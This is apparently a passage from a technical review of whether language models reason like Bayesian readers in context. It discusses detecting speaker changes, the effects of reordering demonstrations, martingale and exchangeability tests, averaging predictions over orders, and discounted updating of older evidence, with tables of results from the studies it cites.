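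Dudley and colleagues proved that a transformer can approximate this predictor to any desired accuracy. In their construction, an attention head averages over all earlier examples, and the network uses each token's position to convert the averages into running totals. Subtracting the total at a candidate change point from the current total leaves only the evidence since that point. Later layers compute each candidate's probability and weight its prediction accordingly.

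The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce them. Dudley and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2-style models on sequences of 30 examples, with the change at a random step from 10 to 20, and tested them on 5,000 sequences with the change at step 12. For models without the exact timing, the error jumped to almost ten times its baseline at the change and took several more examples to come back down. This lag was close to the best possible, because the models tracked the ideal average. A model given the timing in advance avoided most of the jump. It also predicted better before the change, because the timing ruled out an earlier one. The results were similar for a harder task with 40 steps and a change at step 17.

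Old evidence can still be useful after a change. In another version of the task, the new rule was nearly the reverse of the old one, and the informed model used the old data to predict the new rule. The analogue in conversation is a user who says they have been playing devil's advocate.

When a rule changes gradually, it can help to give older examples gradually less weight. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analysed gated linear attention, a variant of attention that multiplies the weight of older examples by a discount factor at each step. When the rule drifted slowly, error was lowest with a discount factor below 1. They also replaced the attention in GPT-2 with this variant and found that it classified the sentiment of film reviews better with a factor of 0.9 than with no discounting. They attribute this to the variant's ability to adapt to non-stationary data, but I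 doubt that drift explains the result, because "positive" and "negative" don't change meaning partway through a prompt. Most chat models also use standard attention, to which the analysis doesn't apply.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary pretrained models on hidden Markov models, the family of random generators that Xie and colleagues assumed. The switching-speaker model belongs to this family, with the speaker as the hidden state. The study gave Qwen and Llama models sequences from 234 such generators, with no further training. Accuracy approached the theoretical optimum in many settings as the sequences grew towards 2,048 observations. This took longer when the hidden state rarely changed, as is usual in a chat, and most chats have far fewer than 2,048 messages.

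Good predictions also don't reveal the method behind them. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied 12 open models in a follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, and found no single algorithm that matched the models' predictions in all 75 settings. They also trained a small transformer on one generator, and it attended mainly to a short window of recent observations. A fixed window can work well when the hidden state changes often, but it would discard good evidence about a speaker who stays the same.

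### Noticing a new persona in mid-dialogue

Some chat models can detect a change of author from style. In *Better Call Claude*, Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues (2025) asked four models to mark where the author changed between sentences in text from Reddit threads. They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real changes a model finds with the share of its reported changes that are real. On a sample of 250 problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86, 0.84 and 0.66 on the easy, medium and hard sets. GPT-4o scored between 0.51 and 0.56, barely above the score of about 0.49 for random guessing. The researchers told the models in the prompt to assume about three authors, which effectively supplied a value of $h$. Claude made more errors on texts where it reported more changes, which suggests that it marked too many.

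A user in a normal chat gives no such warning. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on spliced dialogues, including 330 made from conversations between people with assigned personas. Each spliced dialogue took its first two to four user messages from one conversation and the rest from another. At every later user message, the model had to label it as a continuation or a "pivot" and list the earlier messages that were still relevant. At the splice, the correct list is empty. In a second version, the new speaker's first message began with a cue such as "switching gears". The table shows results for five of the models on the persona dialogues. "Carry-over" is the share of splices at which a model listed any earlier message as relevant.

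| Model | F1 for pivots | F1 with cue | Carry-over | Carry-over with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.84 | 100% | 97% |
| o3 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 31% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.70 | 0.72 | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.64 | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 95% | 93% |

Of the ten models, GPT-4o mini was the best at labelling uncued pivots, yet it listed old messages as relevant at every one. Detecting a new persona and setting aside evidence about the old one are evidently separate abilities. The strongest models also did worse on the persona dialogues than on a matching set of factual questions, where o3 scored 0.97 without cues.

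These scores probably overstate how well the models notice a new persona. The prompt defined a pivot as a switch to a new topic *and* persona, so a model could score well by noticing only the change of topic. On the other hand, all ten models are well behind the current frontier.

Sinha and colleagues also moved the splice to different points in the factual dialogues, from the second user message to the twentieth, and found that F1 for pivots generally fell as the splice came later. Some of this fall would occur even if the model's ability stayed the same, because more messages create more chances for false alarms. Suppose a model catches 90% of pivots and raises a false alarm on 5% of other messages. Its F1 is 0.86 with four other messages per dialogue and 0.63 with nineteen. But Sinha and colleagues report that GPT-4o also caught a smaller share of the late pivots, which the extra false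 alarms can't explain. A reader who assumed a constant $h$ wouldn't show this decline, because they would consider a switch as likely after twenty messages as after two. A reader who was unsure of $h$ could reasonably take a long stable stretch as evidence that switches are rare, so some of the decline may still be rational.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test of order effects uses task-preserving orders, which change neither the meaning of the evidence nor the right answer. That rules out separating answers from their questions or retractions from what they retract, and asking who is speaking "now" when the speaker may have changed. Lists of demonstrations usually come closer to meeting this condition than dialogues do, and researchers have measured how much accuracy models lose when a list is reordered.

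The test should also vary what the text reveals about the speaker. A rational order effect should shrink when the text makes clear that the speaker is constant. For the four utterances in the switching example, the ideal answers are:

| Chance of a switch, $h$ | A-like remarks first | B-like remarks first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
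| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If a model's gap stays near 0.41 even with a prompt specifying that one person wrote all four remarks, an expectation that speakers will switch is a poor explanation for the gap. However, the model might not be using that information, so the experimenter should check separately that it answers questions about the number of speakers correctly.

Keeping the speaker constant removes only the recency effect that comes from possible changes of speaker. The rational primacy effect remains if later remarks are partly reactions to earlier ones. An experimenter can avoid this by using remarks from separate occasions, putting them in random order and saying so in the prompt. Every order is then equally probable, whoever the speaker is, so a coherent reader has no reason to let position affect the conclusion.

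A model that ignored order would pass all of this, as the early dialogue systems might have. The test therefore needs a matching condition in which the text announces a new speaker. A coherent reader should then base its answer about the current speaker mostly on the remarks after the announcement.

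## Demonstration order and the cost of order sensitivity

Shuffling a list of labelled film reviews doesn't change the correct label for the next review, so a coherent reader would give the same answer whatever the order. Researchers have known since 2021 that language models often change their answer when the order changes.

### Early findings with GPT-3

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and asked for the label of a new sentence. They tested all 24 possible orders of the four examples. Some orders gave accuracy above 85%, close to what models achieve after training on the full dataset, while others gave about 50%, no better than chance. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) report a similar range in *Calibrate Before Use* for the version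 of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, whose accuracy varied from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of the examples.

Larger models did better, but not on every task. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters averaged 93.9% on the film reviews, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points. On separating subjective from objective sentences, it averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Lu and colleagues tried fewer orders and example sets on this model because of the expense. Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy but did not reliably narrow the spread.

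An order that works well in one model can work poorly in another. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for the two sizes of GPT-3, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.05. One order gave 88.7% accuracy in the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% in the next largest. These results suggest that good orders don't simply present the evidence more clearly, because if they did, the same orders should work well in different models.

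Under most of the bad orders, the model gave far too many sentences the same label. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to a recency effect. After three positive examples and a final negative one, GPT-3 2.7B labelled nearly 90% of new sentences negative. On factual questions, the model repeated answers from its four examples too often, by 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points from the first example to the last. It also favoured labels frequent in the prompt and words common in its training text.

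These biases mostly shift all the answers in one direction, and the model can still distinguish positive sentences from negative ones. One prompt biased GPT-3 so strongly towards "positive" that the usual 50% cut-off produced many false positives, but a cut-off of 68% gave 94% accuracy. The prompt had added roughly a constant to each sentence's log-odds of being positive, much as a wrong prior would.

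Zhao and colleagues proposed measuring and removing this constant. They replaced the test sentence with "N/A", which has no sentiment, and GPT-3 still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Those are odds of about 1.6 to 1, so the correction divides the odds on "positive" by 1.6 for every real sentence. Across tasks and prompts, this raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. However, when Lu and colleagues applied the correction to different orders of the same examples, accuracy rose but still varied widely between orders, so a constant shift explains only part of the order effect.

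### Recent measurements

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effect of ordering the examples with the effect of choosing them. For each task they drew ten sets of examples, arranged every set in ten random orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions with each of the 100 resulting prompts. They measured the effect of ordering as the standard deviation of accuracy across orders of the same set, averaged over the sets, and the effect of selection as the standard deviation across sets in the same order, averaged over the orders. Across 15 models, the standard deviation was 1.97 percentage points for ordering and 2.25 for selection. The table shows results for five of the models.

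| Model | Spread from ordering (points) | Spread from selection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 |

Larger models' results generally varied less, but GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model in the study, was more sensitive to the order of its examples than to which examples it had. The measures of order and selection sensitivity also overlap, because putting new examples into the same slots changes which content comes first and last. Some of the spread from selection is therefore an order effect.

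A standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders, if the accuracies follow a bell curve. That is far less than the 39-point range in GPT-3 2.7B. The difference probably comes partly from better models and partly from longer lists, since Li and colleagues used 8 to 28 examples.

Even this smaller spread may include some noise, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), a study of 18 models that take images as well as text, subtracts the rate at which answers change when the order stays the same from the rate at which they change under reordering. Li and colleagues' measure includes both the variation between runs and the variation due to order.

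Average accuracy can hide changes to individual answers, since a wrong answer that becomes right cancels out a right answer that becomes wrong. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions rather than the demonstrations. In one comparison, a Llama model almost stopped favouring particular positions when given a reasoning prompt, but its answers still changed about as often when the options were reordered. A measure of how unevenly it recognised correct answers in different positions fell from 5.56 when it answered directly to 0.81 under the reasoning prompt, while its flip rate fell only from about 55% to 53%.

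The size of an order effect also depends on which orders the experimenter tries. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) had models process many items together and, instead of shuffling them randomly, placed the items with the majority label first, in the middle or last. Every model had a gap of at least 40 points between its best and worst patterns, and Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick had gaps of around 90. Random shuffles would seldom produce such extreme cases, because they rarely put all the items of one kind together. These were items for the models to process, not worked examples, but the results show that large order effects still occur in models from 2026.

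### Moving the whole block of examples

In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) kept five examples in a fixed order and moved the whole block to different places in the prompt. They tested ten open models on eight tasks. The table shows average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Position of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 33.6% |
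| Start of the system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of the system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of the user's message, before the question | 68.7% |
| End of the user's message, after the question | 45.2% |

On MMLU, Cobbina and Zhou found that examples worked significantly better in any of the three positions before the question than in the position after it. The three earlier positions did not differ significantly from each other, though Cobbina and Zhou describe their results as a primacy bias. The causal mask may explain why examples work better before the question. If the question comes first, the network has to process its words without any information from the examples.

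No position for the examples was best for every model and task. For Llama 3 70B on grade-school maths problems, adding examples improved 21.5% of answers when the examples came early and 88% when they came after the question.

If the examples are exchangeable, their order shouldn't matter, but the position of the whole block relative to the question still might. Moving the block from the user's message to the system prompt also changes who appears to have supplied the examples, which could matter to a reader who trusts developers and users to different degrees. This move made little difference on MMLU.

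### Testing for Bayesian inference with coin tosses

Accuracy on a quiz can show that a model is sensitive to order, but it doesn't show how far the model's probabilities are from those of an ideal reader. Falck and colleagues therefore used artificial data for which the ideal probabilities are easy to compute. They had three kinds:

- tosses of a coin that lands heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time
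- numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- records of invented patients, half of them with a fever, in which 70% of the feverish patients and 30% of the others had a certain disease

Each prompt stated that the observations were independent and came from the same source, so their order carried no information. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

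The main check uses the martingale property, under which a model's predictions should not change on average as it reads its own invented data. For the coin, it works like this:

1. Put a number of real tosses in the prompt, such as 50.
2. Have the model continue the list with tosses of its own, and repeat this to get 200 separate continuations.
3. Subtract the average of the second half of the continuations from the average of the first half. For a coherent model, the difference should be close to zero.
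4. Run the same procedure with an exact Bayesian predictor many times to find out how large a difference can arise by chance. A model fails if its difference falls outside that range.

A second check compares each invented toss with the one immediately after it and with later ones. In an exchangeable sequence, heads on one toss is equally good evidence of heads on the next toss and on the tenth toss after it. A model fails if nearby tosses are more closely related than distant ones.

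With 50 real tosses and 25 invented ones, most models passed. GPT-4 was the main exception, failing for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 invented tosses. Llama 2 and Mistral also produced continuations ten times the length of the real data, and these drifted steadily towards one outcome.

The failures on long continuations happen partly because small chances of error accumulate. Falck and colleagues point out that a model with a small chance of deviating at each step will probably deviate at some point in a long run. With a 1% chance per step, the chance of at least one deviation is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore concentrated on fairly short continuations and discarded outlying ones.

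On the other data, models failed even on short continuations. With 100 real numbers from a distribution with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed at least one check. GPT-3.5 instead generated numbers with too little variance (0.71). Any Bayesian predictor that knew the true variance was 1 would generate numbers with a variance of at least 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to it. On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the Bayesian predictor.

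Falck and colleagues also tested whether the models became more certain at the right rate. After $n$ real tosses of a fair coin, they had each model generate $n/2$ more and recorded the share of heads. The spread of this share across many continuations reflects how uncertain the model is about the coin. For an ordinary Bayesian, the spread shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves it. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 were closer to the Bayesian rate.

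From these results, Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in large language models is not Bayesian. The martingale failures are strong evidence because they count against Bayesian inference with any prior, not just the prior used in the comparison. The uncertainty check is weaker evidence because it excludes only Bayesian models with reasonably well-behaved priors.

The two instruction-tuned models generally did worst. This is relevant to chatbots, since instruction tuning is a form of post-training and all chatbots have some post-training, but the comparison involves few models. When Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin-toss sequences similar to the test data, it came closer to passing but still failed some checks.

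In their martingale tests, Falck and colleagues shuffled the real observations before each continuation, so their results average over many orders and do not directly measure the effect of reordering the evidence. Lei and Cooper (2026) tested this effect more directly in *Elicitation Matters*. They gave language models, including GPT-4o, points from an unknown curve one at a time, in different orders. They ran the same sequences through a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for estimating curves. The Gaussian process always reached the same final state from the same points, whatever their order, but the language models could reach different ones. The language models' confidence also fell before it recovered, and it fell earlier when the most informative points came first.

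### The cost of using a single order

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models violate exchangeability, but argue that it is more useful to ask how much this worsens the models' predictions.

They measure this with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, so giving the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 means a loss of one bit, and giving it 1/4 means a loss of two. If an ideal Bayesian predicts with distribution $b$ and a model with $q$, the model's expected extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $b$ to $q$, written $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q)$. It is zero only if the two predictions agree.

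Let $q^g$ be the model's prediction when the examples are in order $g$, and let $\bar q$ be the average of its predictions over all the orders under consideration. Chlon and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0$$

The left side is the expected extra loss from using one randomly chosen order. The first term on the right is the extra loss that remains after averaging the predictions over orders. The second, $J$, is the extra loss from using a single order instead of averaging.

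For example, suppose the ideal probability of heads is 50%, and a model gives 60% after one order of the evidence and 80% after another. The extra losses are 0.029 and 0.322 bits, an average of 0.176. The averaged prediction of 70% has an extra loss of 0.126 bits, and the remaining 0.050 bits are $J$. If the model had instead given 40% and 60%, the averaged prediction would have equaled the ideal 50%, and the entire extra loss of 0.029 bits would have come from order sensitivity.

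$J$ can't be negative because the logarithm of an average is always at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Averaging the predictions before scoring them therefore never gives a worse expected score. If all the orders give the same prediction, $J$ is zero. The formula requires the ideal prediction to be the same in every order, so it applies only to task-preserving orders.

Chlon and colleagues measured the extra loss on sequences of random symbols, using two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. After 256 examples, the extra loss per prediction was as follows:

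| Data | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | 0.020 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Four symbols | 0.039 bits | 0.022 bits |

These figures are the total extra loss from a single order, which combines the loss from order sensitivity with errors that averaging would not remove. Neither part can be negative, so the figures are upper limits on the average loss from order sensitivity in these tests. For comparison, even the best predictor of a fair coin flip has an expected loss of one bit. Before scoring, Chlon and colleagues mixed a uniform distribution, with a weight of 1%, into the model's probabilities to prevent extremely large losses.

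The tests with 256 examples are favourable to the models. With so much data, a Bayesian and someone who just counts how often each symbol has appeared will make almost the same predictions, so a good score isn't specific evidence of Bayesian inference. Chlon and colleagues acknowledge this and also compared the two methods on shorter lists. With two symbols and four examples, the 7B model's prediction, averaged over orders, was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian's than to the counter's. This is better evidence for the Bayesian account, but only for the averaged prediction.

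The models were also less accurate with less data. On the four-symbol task, the 7B model's order-averaged prediction differed from the ideal by 0.116 bits after four examples and 0.005 bits after 256. (These figures use the divergence in the opposite direction, so subtracting them from the totals in the table doesn't give $J$.) Errors were also larger on harder tasks. After 100 examples, the 7B model's extra loss was 0.131 bits when it predicted digits that depended on one other number, and 0.318 bits when they depended on two. It is unclear how much of this comes from order, but the losses of a few hundredths of a bit come from the easiest tasks and the longest lists.

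### Averaging over orders as a remedy

The formula suggests a simple remedy, which is to run the model on several orders of the same examples and average the resulting probabilities. An average over every possible order can't depend on the original order. But eight examples have 40,320 orders, so in practice one has to use a sample.

Chlon and colleagues tried this on 1,200 MMLU questions with Qwen2.5 7B, using eight examples and 16 random orders for each question. Log loss fell by 0.0023, from 0.7235 to 0.7212. If the loss is in natural-log units, that amounts to a relative increase of about 0.2% in the probability of the right answer in a typical case. The drop in log loss was statistically significant, but the rise in accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1% was not.

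Most of the mistakes on MMLU did not depend on order. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of them the model was wrong in all 16 orders. The probability of the right answer varied between orders, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points for a typical question, but this rarely changed the model's choice.

Averaging helped more on other tasks. On multiple-choice maths questions, averaging over eight orders reduced log loss from 1.542 to 1.495, though accuracy stayed at about 43%. Chlon and colleagues also tested 3,059 factual questions, each with 3 to 60 passages of evidence. Averaging over the order of the passages reduced the loss by 0.104 natural-log units per token for Qwen2.5 7B, about 45 times the gain on MMLU, but by only 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B. The larger gains may arise because the passages contain the evidence for the answer, whereas a model can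 often answer an MMLU question from what it learned in training. If so, a speaker's remarks are more like the passages, because a model usually knows nothing else about the speaker.

Another approach is to search for an order that works well. Lu and colleagues had the model generate sentences and chose orders under which it used the labels in balanced proportions. This improved accuracy by an average of 13% (relative) across 11 tasks, without extra labelled data. Li and colleagues instead tried up to 128 orders on a separate set of labelled questions. For classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order. But the best order for one set of maths problems was no better than a random one for another set.

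A successful search for a better demonstration order makes the model's answers more accurate but leaves the model as sensitive to order as before. This helps little if the goal is to know what the evidence supports, because when two orders lead to different conclusions about a new case, having chosen one of them is no reason to trust its conclusion over the other.

Training can reduce order sensitivity. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) reports that order affected a large share of test items in Llama 3.2 3B, and proposes a training method to reduce this effect. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a transformer trained specifically for Bayesian prediction. On a simple classification problem with 20 examples, its predictions barely changed across ten random orders and stayed close to the ideal, although its design did not force it to ignore order. Chlon and colleagues found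 almost no order sensitivity in small transformers trained without positional encoding, but a chatbot has to use word order.

Averaging over orders would not correct a model that gives every piece of evidence half its proper weight. It is also inappropriate for much of an ordinary conversation, where order carries meaning.

### How much a small cost can hide

The findings of Falck and colleagues and Chlon and colleagues are compatible. Falck and colleagues show that several language models are not exact Bayesian reasoners on exchangeable data. Chlon and colleagues agree, but show that a model can still predict the next symbol almost as well as an exact Bayesian reasoner when the task is simple and the list is long. A model may predict well one step at a time from real data and still drift when it continues from its own output.

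Small losses also add up. If a model loses 0.02 bits more than the ideal Bayesian on each of 100 predictions, the total is 2 bits, and the ideal Bayesian will typically have given the full sequence about four times the probability the model did. How much this matters depends on the use, and it hardly matters to someone who wants a reasonable guess about the next symbol.

Predictions can differ a lot between orders even when the extra loss is only 0.02 bits, because small errors in probability have very little effect on log loss. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average extra loss limits how far apart the predictions from two random orders can typically be. In the two-symbol tests, this limit is about 12 percentage points for the 14B model and 17 for the 7B model. The actual differences may be much smaller, but the loss figures alone don't rule out differences of this size.

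Neither study used evidence about a speaker. The data were coin tosses, numbers, invented medical records, quiz questions and passages about facts. For speaker inference, the loss on the next observation can be an especially insensitive measure of order effects. In the earlier example, speaker A jokes in 60% of remarks and speaker B in 20%. If the correct probability for A is 0.75, the chance that the next remark is a joke is 50%. If an unlucky order of the evidence leads a model to put the probability of A at 0.95 instead, it will predict a joke with 58% probability, and its expected extra loss will be only 0.019 bits.

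That loss is about the same as the 7B model's in the two-symbol test, but the odds on A have risen from 3:1 to 19:1. If speaker A were an adult and speaker B a child, a chatbot that had to be 90% confident it was talking to an adult before discussing an adult topic would discuss it after one order of the remarks and refuse after another. An experiment on order and speaker inference therefore has to measure the probability of each speaker hypothesis directly, as well as the model's predictions of what the speaker will say next.

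## Recency and the discounting of older evidence

The simplest formula for a recency effect shrinks everything a reader has concluded so far by a fixed fraction before adding each new piece of evidence. Write $L_n$ for the log-odds between two speaker hypotheses after $n$ utterances, and $\ell_n$ for the log-likelihood ratio of the latest one. Discounted updating is the rule

$$L_n=\gamma L_{n-1}+\ell_n$$

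where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=1$ the rule is exact Bayesian updating, and at $\gamma=0$ only the latest utterance counts. Two studies have fitted rules of this kind to language models, and every model had a $\gamma$ below 1. But the data in both studies changed halfway through, so a good reasoner would have discounted too.

### How discounting works

Applying the rule $n$ times gives

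$$L_n=\gamma^{n}L_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,n-i}\,\ell_i$$

An utterance from $k$ steps back keeps a share $\gamma^k$ of its original weight. With $\gamma=0.8$, a remark from ten steps back keeps about 11%. The prior log-odds, $L_0$, fade in the same way, so a discounting reader gradually forgets which speakers are common as well as what the current speaker said earlier.

Over a long conversation the weights add up to $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the reader's effective memory, measured in observations. For $\gamma=0.8$ it is 5. This finite memory limits how confident the reader can become. If every remark favours speaker A by 2 to 1, an exact Bayesian's odds on A double with each remark, while the odds of a reader with $\gamma=0.8$ level off at $2^5$, or 32 to 1.

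The earlier example with four utterances had prior odds of 1 to 4 on speaker A and likelihood ratios of 4, 3, 1/2 and 2. With $\gamma=0.8$, the base-10 log-odds start at −0.60. Discounting takes them to −0.48, and the first utterance adds 0.60, for a total of 0.12. The next three totals are 0.57, 0.16 and 0.43, and the last of these is a probability of 0.73. Other orders give different answers:

| Order of the likelihood ratios | Exact updating | Discounted, γ = 0.8 |
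|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1/2, 2 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 2, 1/2, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1/2, 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The last two rows show the highest and lowest answers among all 24 orders. The discounted answers rise further above 0.75 than they fall below it, partly because the prior, which was against A, is discounted too. After four utterances, prior odds of 1 to 4 count only as much as odds of 1 to 1.8.

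### Coins and dice that change halfway

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open models a sentence listing coin flips and recorded the probability the models assigned to "heads" as the next result. In one experiment the list had 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the last 50 from a coin that lands heads 25% of the time.

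They compared the models with a learner that keeps running counts of heads and tails. Before adding each new flip, the learner multiplies both counts by $\gamma$, and it estimates the probability of heads as the share of heads in the total. The total settles at $1/(1-\gamma)$, so effective memory has the same meaning as before. The table shows the $\gamma$ that best fitted each model and the effective memory it implies.

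| Model | Fitted γ | Effective memory (flips) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with "a slight discount factor". That description fits the top three rows of the table. In the bottom row, the latest flip has 69% of the weight, so the estimate mostly reflects that one flip.

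They also attribute most of the models' errors to bad priors, since all the models favoured heads before seeing any flips. This can explain errors early in the list, but it is a poor explanation for later ones, because at $\gamma=0.88$, from their own fits, less than 0.2% of the prior's weight is left after 50 flips.

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the experiment to other kinds of data. They used 100 rolls of a die whose favoured face changed at step 51, and 100 numbers from a normal distribution whose mean dropped from 2 to −2 at the same step. Their rule raises the old posterior to the power $\gamma$ before each update, which for two hypotheses is the same as the log-odds rule above. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, and every fitted $\gamma$ was below 1.

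Zhang and colleagues found that models discounted older evidence more after instruction tuning. Gupta and colleagues found the same for Llama and Gemma, but in their coin experiment Mistral discounted it less after tuning, with its discount factor rising from 0.69 to 0.91. If instruction tuning does generally increase discounting, the effect would apply to chatbots, which are instruction-tuned, but three pairs of small models with one exception are not enough to establish this.

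The models' predictions stayed close to the fitted rule. Zhang and colleagues divide total error into the gap between the model and its best-fitting discounted learner and the gap between that learner and the truth. The first gap was typically less than 13% of the total, and they conclude that the models are proficient "discounted updaters". However, any learner that has to discover a change will be far from the truth for a while afterwards, which inflates the total and makes the first gap look small by comparison. They also did not compare the discounted learner with one that looks for change points, so the fit does not show that models forget at a constant rate.

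One of their results could be a sign of something closer to change detection, but it also fits a model that tracks only the last few rolls. They used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the model's internal states at the 100 steps into two groups, and the groups matched the steps before and after the change almost perfectly. A model that tracked only the last few rolls would also be in a different state after the change.

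Models' choices also show recency. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that when GPT and Gemini models chose repeatedly between two options, their choices depended almost entirely on the outcome of the previous trial. In one task, two trials after the better option had paid more, the models picked it only 50 to 55% of the time. People drew on outcomes from further back.

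### When discounting is the right response

Tran, Steenhuis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting as a Feature* that discounting is useful. They use the same rule as Zhang and colleagues and compare it to human memory, which also has to balance stability against adapting to new conditions. The argument is reasonable, but the paper has no evidence for it. It reports no fitted $\gamma$ or human forgetting curves, and its experiments test a different method, Reflective Confidence, in which a model re-examines steps of its reasoning when its confidence drops.

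A simple calculation supports their argument better. Suppose a learner with no prior applies the counting rule to the 100 flips in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. A low $\gamma$ makes its estimate jump around with every flip, and a high one makes it slow to adjust to the new coin. Its total expected squared error is lowest at a $\gamma$ of about 0.88, almost exactly the fitted value for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-2, so these two models discounted older flips by about the right amount.

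A learner with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's $\gamma$ of 0.47 has 2.6 times the minimum error on this task, about the same as a learner that never discounts. This doesn't show that the model was losing evidence, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the coin would change only once, and a reader who expected frequent changes would also discount older evidence quickly. The best $\gamma$ also depends on the size of the change. For the normal distribution in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the mean moved by four standard deviations, the same calculation gives about 0.66.

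A $\gamma$ below 1 on sequences like these could therefore reflect either sensible adaptation or loss of early evidence. Fitting $\gamma$ to sequences from a source that never changes, with a prompt that says so, would separate the two. An ideal reader would have a $\gamma$ of 1 there, so anything lower would be lost evidence. The loss would be easy to see in a long sequence. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, an ideal reader's estimate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points after 100 flips, and this keeps shrinking. With $\gamma=0.88$ it stays at 11 points however long the sequence runs, and with $\gamma=0.47$ at 26. Gupta and colleagues tested unchanging coins and found that the models came closer to the right probability as the list grew, but neither they nor Zhang and colleagues fitted $\gamma$ to such lists.

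### Sources that stay the same

The small losses that Chlon and colleagues measured on long two-symbol lists limit how heavily the models could be discounting older symbols. If discounting caused all of the loss, $\gamma$ would be about 0.94 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.96 for the 14B model. This rules out the severe forgetting at the bottom of Gupta and colleagues' table, at least for these models and data. The effective memory could still be as short as 16 to 26 symbols, because a short window is enough to estimate a coin's bias fairly well.

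Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, fitted a memory parameter directly. In their game, one of four buttons, the same one throughout, shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The memory parameter, $\beta$, is zero if all rounds count equally. A positive $\beta$ means recency, with a discount factor of $e^{-\beta}$. A negative $\beta$ means primacy, with weights that shrink from the first round onwards.

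| Player | β without extended reasoning | β with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.255 | −0.056 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.071 | −0.037 |
| Grok 3 mini | −0.012 | 0.013 |
| GPT-5 | −0.037 | −0.005 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.089 | −0.013 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.101 | −0.019 |
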